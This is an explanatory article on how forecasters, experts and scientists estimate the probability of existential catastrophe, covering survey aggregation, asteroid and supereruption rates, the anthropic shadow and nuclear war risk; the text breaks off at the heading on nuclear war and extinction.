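# How people estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, and why communities disagree

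## What a probability of existential catastrophe means

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its future prospects. Scientists, forecasters, campaigners and members of the public have estimated the probability of such an event. They usually consider one hazard at a time, such as asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI). Their estimates often differ by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a factor of many thousands.

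From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament on existential catastrophe with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with top records of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. The other 89 were experts, including domain experts, who study a particular hazard professionally. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Both groups answered the same questions and had months to argue. One group may know something the other doesn't, or the gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. Finding out which requires care about what the numbers mean.

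Some probabilities are frequencies. For example, an insurer can count past floods to work out that 1% of the houses in a district flood each year. But Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events cannot settle the risk. Most of the disputed numbers are therefore credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1.

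*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) distinguishes a person's credence in a claim, which is how likely they think it is, from the claim's evidential probability. The evidential probability is how likely the evidence makes the claim, whether or not anyone has worked it out. If evidence always supports exactly one probability, two people who share all their evidence but assign different probabilities cannot both be right. Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever supports a single exact probability.

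### Which event

According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so it would count as extinction even if a few small groups survived. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Surveys about AI often add disempowerment, which means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not it goes extinct.

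A war that kills a billion people in one year, about 12% of everyone alive, is a global catastrophe. If the same deaths were spread evenly over ten years, the war would not qualify, because no more than about 6% would die in any five-year period. Neither war is extinction, because more than seven billion people survive. Either is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never regain an advanced civilisation, even over the centuries that follow. Either is disempowerment only if humanity as a whole permanently loses control, so one country defeating another does not count.

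Other thresholds for catastrophe are far lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, meaning roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths, so the two figures are barely comparable.

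Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on values. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%. Under that definition, two people who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the field for defining existential risk by lost value instead of extinction. Estimating only the probability of extinction avoids these value judgments but leaves out outcomes such as permanent tyranny.

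The loosest term is p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "Doom" in such lists can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, and people often don't state a date.

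### By when

The end date of an estimate matters because small annual risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through a century is (1 − *p*)^100, so the chance of catastrophe within the century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. An annual risk of 0.01% becomes 1% over a century, 0.1% becomes 9.5%, and 1% becomes 63%.

If the annual risk is constant over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the superforecasters' 1% is equivalent to about 0.013% a year and the experts' 6% to about 0.08%. The same arithmetic can be used to compare estimates with different deadlines. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six covers the hundred years to 2120. At a constant annual risk, that is about 13% over 78 years, so the longer period explains little of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters. Ord was also estimating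 existential catastrophe, which is broader than the extinction the superforecasters were estimating.

Constant risk is a simplifying assumption, though. The superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A constant rate would imply about 0.14% by 2050, but they estimated 0.03%, so they expected most of the risk to come after 2050.

The period a question covers can also make groups seem to disagree more than they do. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project with two small groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical. The worried group's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptical group's was 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, their estimates were 40%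 and 30%. Some of that convergence must come from the broader set, which also included a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing.

### One number from many answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

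The mean and median diverge because the answers span several orders of magnitude. If five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 14.2%, and 12 points of the mean come from the last person. If the most sceptical person's answer fell from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion, the mean would barely change. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.6%. Writers can therefore quote either an alarming or a reassuring figure from the same survey without misquoting it.

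Multiplying the median estimates for each step can also give a different result from the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people estimate the chance that a dangerous technology arrives, and then the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Their pairs of estimates are 90% and 1%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, which have a median of 9%.

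### Who gives the numbers, and how

Natural-hazard scientists study asteroids and volcanoes, while nuclear, biosecurity and climate specialists each work on a danger that people create or can make worse. Existential risk researchers, many of them at dedicated institutes, compare hazards with one another. Machine-learning researchers build AI systems, and AI safety researchers work on preventing catastrophic harm from those systems. The two are treated as separate groups here because many AI experts have had little exposure to core safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports this finding. The other groups are superforecasters, campaigners and the public. Some people belong to several groups.

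Estimation methods vary as much as the people who use them. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and informally rated ten methods on four criteria. The table shows their ratings of the main methods on two of those criteria.

| Method | How it yields a number | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
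|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Count past events, or extrapolate from smaller ones | Low | Low |
| Scientific models | Adapt an existing model, for instance of the climate | High | High |
| Chains of conditional steps | Multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster | Low; medium for fault trees, which map many routes to failure | Low |
| Expert surveys | Average many separate opinions | Medium | Low |
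| Structured panels | Experts exchange reasons, then revise | Medium to high | Medium |
| Forecasters weighted by past accuracy | Give better predictors more say | Low to medium | Low |
| Individual judgement | One person reflects and names a figure | Low to medium | Very low |

No method came out best. Adapting a good scientific model scores well, but few small research groups can do it. Individual judgement is probably popular because it requires only one person.

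A clear method does not guarantee a stable answer either. To estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic, one can multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that the infection then escapes control. Beard and colleagues found that two teams had used this same simple model and reached answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart, entirely because their inputs differed.

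The choice of method also depends on the hazard. Asteroids have left craters that researchers can count, whereas every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes evidence on AI risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". A table that lists one in a million for an asteroid beside 5% for AI therefore combines an estimate based on past impacts with one based at least partly on opinion.

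Averaging opinions helps when people judge independently and their errors cancel, but agreement alone is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI language models answered a question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their estimates are far from independent.

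Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured panels, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of one another's reasons between rounds. At the time, nobody had used it to quantify existential risk. The 2026 study of 24 AI risks did use it, but for a much lower threshold. Beard and colleagues also noted that no superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction, which some then did in the 2022 tournament. Researchers have also developed the method of breaking a risk into a chain of steps. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk.

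These methods rely on two ways of thinking, the outside view and the inside view. Someone taking the outside view of whether a new restaurant will fail starts with the share of restaurants that close within three years. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. Someone taking the inside view studies this restaurant's cook, rent and street. The outside view is awkward to apply to extinction because someone must first decide which past cases are similar. Advanced AI might belong with earlier inventions, none of which ended humanity, or it might equally belong with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable one.

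The usual way to judge an estimator is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster says 10%, it rains about one time in ten. Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the subject a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Even if humanity reaches 2100, someone who finds the 1% and 6% estimates equally credible today should then favour the 1% by only about 51 to 49.

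### Better information and other influences

Some disagreements disappear once people agree on the event, the date and the way of summarising answers. Differences in these choices can't explain the gap between the tournament's 6% and 1%, since the institute held all three fixed.

Estimates may still differ because some people have better information. This includes facts about a hazard, a sounder understanding of how it could kill people, and skill at turning evidence into probabilities. That skill is separate from knowing the facts, since a virologist can know a great deal about a virus and have little feel for the difference between 1% and 0.01%. If better information explains the difference, people who acquire it should move towards the estimates of those who already had it, and those who have it should forecast more accurately on related questions that resolve sooner.

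*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not materially change each other's views. The two groups were also about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Neither test would have detected a forecasting advantage that appears only over decades.

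Estimates can also shift for reasons that have no bearing on whether the catastrophe will happen, such as the format of the question, loyalty to a group, a career that depends on one answer, or a wish that the danger be large or small. A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins or responds, rather than from what members learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a likely example. Before an event at Harvard University on the dangers of AI, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5% on a similar question. The audience had chosen to attend, but some of the gap may also exist because they answered a slightly different question, in ranges instead of exact figures, more than two years later.

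However, a self-selected audience can also be an informed one. Some of these people may have come because they had already studied the arguments and found them sound. The gap between 50% and 5% cannot show how many did, and someone would have to find out what they knew to tell.

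## Estimates from records: asteroids, volcanoes and humanity's survival so far

Estimates for some natural hazards depend little on who makes them, because they come from counting. Many natural scientists think a probability deserves trust only if it rests on how often something has happened, or on a physical model that other people can check. Anyone who doubts an impact rate can recount the craters or recompute the orbits, and an optimist and a pessimist who do so should get much the same answer. Opinions about an event that has never happened can't be checked this way.

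### Asteroids

The oldest evidence comes from impact craters. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, report about 200 recognised craters on Earth. Most are less than 650 million years old, because erosion, sediment, lava and the movement of the crust have wiped out older ones. The best known is Chicxulub in Mexico, which is about 180 km across. An asteroid roughly 10 km wide made it 66 million years ago, and scientists link that impact to the extinction of the dinosaurs. There are too few giant craters to calculate a reliable impact rate, so astronomers count the asteroids that could still hit Earth.

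Between 2013 and 2022 the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Any survey misses objects that are too faint or never cross the telescope's field of view. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, correct for this by simulating large numbers of objects on every kind of orbit and working out what share of them the survey would have detected. If the survey would detect a quarter of the objects of some kind and it found 50, there are probably about 200. A small pale object can look as bright as a large dark one, so to estimate size from brightness the team used infrared measurements of 428 objects, which show how much light each one reflects. They estimate that 830 near-Earth objects, give or take 60, are wider than 1 km.

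Each object of about that size has slightly less than a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, so 830 objects would produce about 1.6 impacts per million years.

In 2021 Nesvorný and colleagues used another method to estimate how often the largest asteroids hit. They simulated the paths of nearly 130,000 copies of asteroids from the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, over a billion years and counted the collisions. They estimated 16 to 32 impacts by asteroids over 5 km wide per billion years, and the later work based on sky surveys gives about 30. The table combines the results and shows the chance per century, calculated from the intervals.

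| Diameter of asteroid | Average time between impacts | Chance of an impact in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years | About 1 in 200 |
| Over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Over 5 km | 30 to 60 million years | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 600,000 |
| Over 10 km | 250 to 500 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million |

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, compare eight estimates of the impact rate for the smallest of these sizes. The highest is 50 times the lowest, a much smaller gap than the seven orders of magnitude between the two estimates of laboratory influenza risk. The astronomer Ernst Öpik estimated 4.6 impacts per 100,000 years in 1958, and an estimate from 2024 is 4, a small change given how enormously telescopes improved in between. Nugent and colleagues infer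 that the undiscovered objects are mostly "known unknowns", on orbits like those of the objects already found. A possible exception is objects from other star systems, which astronomers have rarely seen.

These rates are long-run averages, but astronomers also know where many individual asteroids are heading. No known asteroid over 140 m has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimates that surveys have found about 38% of near-Earth asteroids of that size, and expects the share to reach about 76% by the end of a five-year survey by NASA's NEO Surveyor mission. Each asteroid that astronomers find and rule out lowers the probability people should assign to an impact this century, even though the long-run frequency stays the same.

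Estimating the risk of extinction from asteroids requires both an impact rate and an estimate of how many people an impact would kill. Estimates of the asteroid size that could threaten civilisation start at about 1.5 km. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003) considers a 3 km asteroid, which could bring on "a new Dark Age" and kill a billion people or more. To cause extinction, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Dust from a large enough impact might do this by blocking sunlight until photosynthesis stopped.

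Nobody can properly test a model of such effects. Nugent and colleagues explain that researchers instead rely on evidence from past impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. But the impact rate still limits the risk from asteroids over 5 km to at most about 1 in 300,000 per century, even if every such impact would kill everyone.

### Supereruptions

Volcanologists have no equivalent of a sky survey, so they estimate eruption rates from old volcanic craters, ash layers and ice cores. These estimates are much less stable than those for asteroids. For supereruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000 years. The revision raises the chance of a supereruption in a given century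 from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 170.

At the newer rate, about a dozen supereruptions would have happened in the past 200,000 years, and humanity survived them all. If each had carried a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving twelve would have been about 1 in 4,000. So if supereruptions are that common, most of them are probably survivable, and the chance of extinction doesn't rise by the same factor of 65.

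The most severe eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom write in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it may have cut the human population to about 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are more doubtful, because communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time. Scientists link some flood basalts, which are far larger outpourings of lava, to mass extinctions, but flood basalts happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

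### The survival record

Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by using humanity's survival as their data. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the annual risk from all natural causes together cannot have been very high.

If the annual risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − μ)^200,000. That chance is about 0.6 in a million at μ = 1/14,000 and about 10% at μ = 1/87,000. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from older ancestors gives lower limits.

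| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

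These figures show how likely survival would be at a given level of risk, not how likely that level of risk is. Someone with good independent evidence for an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 could still believe it, since events with a 10% chance are common. Someone who believed the annual risk was 1 in 14,000 would need evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of a million to one. These annual risks are also only upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower.

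Other records also give rates well below the limit of 1 in 14,000 per year. The typical hominin species (one on the human branch of the ape family) lasted about 970,000 years, after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

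Supereruptions come closest to exceeding the limit. The paper describes the newer estimate of their rate, one every 17,000 years, as higher than 1 in 14,000 per year, but it is slightly lower. It is higher than 1 in 87,000 per year, though that would matter only if a large share of supereruptions could end humanity.

### The anthropic shadow

If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count the years it had survived. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could have lived to observe.

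In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption like Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Across 1,000 such planets, the eruption would happen on 500 and kill everyone on 450. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took their records at face value would put the chance at 9% when it is 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say the historical record deserves no confidence at all. This objection largely doesn't apply to asteroid counts, because they come from telescopes.

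Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias affects their limit on extinction risk by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, in which that ability arises by chance, the bias raises the limit by less than a factor of two. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would have done so early and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. The limit fails only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of developing sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

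Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no correction, because long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare and the factor of 5.5 leaves that evidence out.

Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods of a million years, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Humanity had a 0.14% chance of lasting this long at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower rate, so its survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. But among planets where people survived, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, these two results favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin by exactly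 the same ratio.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that humanity had died out, so the shadow can't distort the Martian's estimate. Because the Martian and a human scientist know the same facts about eruptions, Thomas concludes that they should give the same estimate.

This reply relies on the disputed assumption that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. The dispute makes little difference to the limit derived from the survival record. That limit stays at 1 in 14,000 if Thomas is right, and rises only to about 1 in 12,000 under the simplest model of the bias.

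### When the calculation might be wrong

Very small probabilities have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the argument is sound", and read P(X|A) as the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is then:

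P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth) to the total risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had calculated 10% instead, the same possible flaw would have made almost no difference.

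A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious mistakes happen even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

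The other assumption is much harder to defend. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million when the argument is flawed, the total would be only about two in a billion. The answer therefore depends heavily on a guess about how likely catastrophe would be if the science were wrong, and reasonable people can guess very differently.

Particle colliders are the best-known case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started, physicists considered whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more energetic, and that the Moon and the stars have survived. An influential calculation put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If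 each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could have observed a universe in which such a disaster had destroyed their own planet, which is the anthropic shadow again. They corrected for it with evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that the collider had run for five years on a flawed safety argument. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the original argument was sound on this point and the objection was mistaken, so either way capable people reasoned wrongly about a very unlikely disaster.

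Physicists used several layers of argument to make the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Well-supported theories imply that any tiny black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black hole should keep its electric charge. Any black holes that cosmic rays make would then be as dangerous as the collider's, and the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays. If the black hole could lose its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or belong to a type that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require every layer to fail, so the case is much stronger than a single argument. Ord and colleagues still thought it should not be the final assessment of the risk.

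Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on that safety case, has spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises such figures because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than the chance it describes.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid people from dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so is perfectly safe. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it.

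Asteroid estimates are less exposed to hidden errors because different methods give similar rates. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years also limits how high the total natural risk could be, even if every model of asteroids and volcanoes were mistaken.

### Hazards without a long record

Over the 78 years from the 2022 forecasting tournament to 2100, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.09%. If natural risk is below that level, it accounts for less than a tenth of the superforecasters' 1% and an even smaller share of the domain experts' 6% and Ord's one in six. The gap between the two groups of forecasters must then come almost entirely from their estimates of dangers that people create or make worse.

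The survival record can't settle that disagreement, because it puts an upper limit only on estimates of risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and even if they carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving this long would be 45%. Modern life can also change natural hazards, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. The record still constrains estimates of those hazards a little, because someone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it at least 14 times.

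Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they have no long record of human-made risks to draw on. They start with President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, then suppose that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction. The resulting risk for that year is more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk, but neither input comes from counting past events.

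## Estimates from partial records and models: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change all have a history that specialists can study, but none of them has come close to ending humanity. An estimate of the extinction risk from any of them therefore has two parts, and there is far more evidence for the first:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction if the event happens)

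If a major nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and 1 in 100 such wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction from nuclear war is 0.1%. Someone who accepts the 10% but thinks only 1 in 10,000 such wars would kill everyone gets 0.001%.

### Nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that alone is weak evidence that the risk is low. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, starting in 1955. An annual risk of 1% would have given a 52% chance of peace throughout, and a risk of 0.1% a 94% chance, so peace was less than twice as likely at the lower rate.

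Hellman draws more evidence from the record by including near misses. He compares nuclear deterrence to Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash began the same way, so engineers who had studied the earlier failures could have seen that the perfect record was misleading.

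The most alarming nuclear examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer persuaded him not to use it. Hellman thinks around 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it.

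In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, counting only wars that start from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes the first steps of the calculation. Hellman identified three events that could have set off such a crisis, including the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, which gave a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did lead to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that happening after such an event at 33%. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of a major crisis each year. He then put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. His final range follows if the first use of a weapon also has a 10% to 50% chance of growing into a full-scale war.

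The early steps rely on counts, but those counts are only three and one. The later steps are judgements, and people who lived through the Cuban missile crisis judged its risk very differently. President Kennedy put the odds at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply 0.015%.

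Hellman now favours about 1% a year. He thinks 10% is too high because the world has survived 66 years, and 0.1% is too low because it would mean that only about one in 15 major crises ends in nuclear war. The lower limit depends on his view that the Cuban crisis had a greater than one in 15 chance of ending in nuclear war. Later discoveries support him to some extent, since American decision-makers in 1962 did not know about the torpedo or the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. But near misses are also evidence of restraint. An officer's objection prevented the torpedo's launch, and a sceptic can argue that people who are about to start a nuclear war usually find a reason to stop.

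Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They used a fault tree to map the combinations of failures that could lead to such a launch. In a fault tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen and adds the rates of failures that would each be enough alone.

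Some of the inputs came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when warning systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year. More serious alarms, which called for a formal threat assessment, came twice a year in three of the seven years and not at all in the other four. The hardest input to estimate was the chance that leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm, because they have never done so. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the absence of launches. After *n* alarms without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of 1/(*n* + 2). Eight alarms without a launch would give 10%, even if the true figure were one in a million.

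Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median annual probability of inadvertent war was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, but the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. They advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to the ranges and overall trends. They also took their estimate of how often crises happen largely from Hellman, so their results are not independent of his.

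In a survey, experts can estimate a probability without specifying every step. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), US Senator Richard Lugar asked experts about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world. The median answers were 10% within five years and 20% within ten, while CBS News reported averages of 16.4% and 29.2%. Most respondents expected terrorists to be responsible for any attack, so these figures mainly describe the risk of losing part of a city.

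The largest survey of nuclear specialists used a much higher threshold. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk. The researchers first interviewed experienced specialists to find questions on which experts disagree. They then recruited 110 experts with at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree, and asked people to nominate colleagues who shared their views and colleagues who did not. Forty-one superforecasters also took part, and 401 members of the public answered a shorter version. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys.

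| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

At Hellman's rate of 1% a year, the chance of a major war between 2024 and 2045 would be 19%, just above the range covered by the middle half of the experts' answers.

People with high estimates pointed to tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. People with low estimates cited deterrence and better safety mechanisms, and some argued that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities. When Williams and colleagues asked participants to choose between statements about deterrence, escalation, disarmament and nuclear energy, they found no statistically significant difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

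The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a single year by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 1.8%. Both groups said that such fighting would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts had started with a risk of 5% and the superforecasters with 1%, so tripling gives about 15% and 3%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but they suggest that the groups disagree about whether a war would start and even more about whether it would then kill 10 million people.

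Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### From nuclear war to extinction

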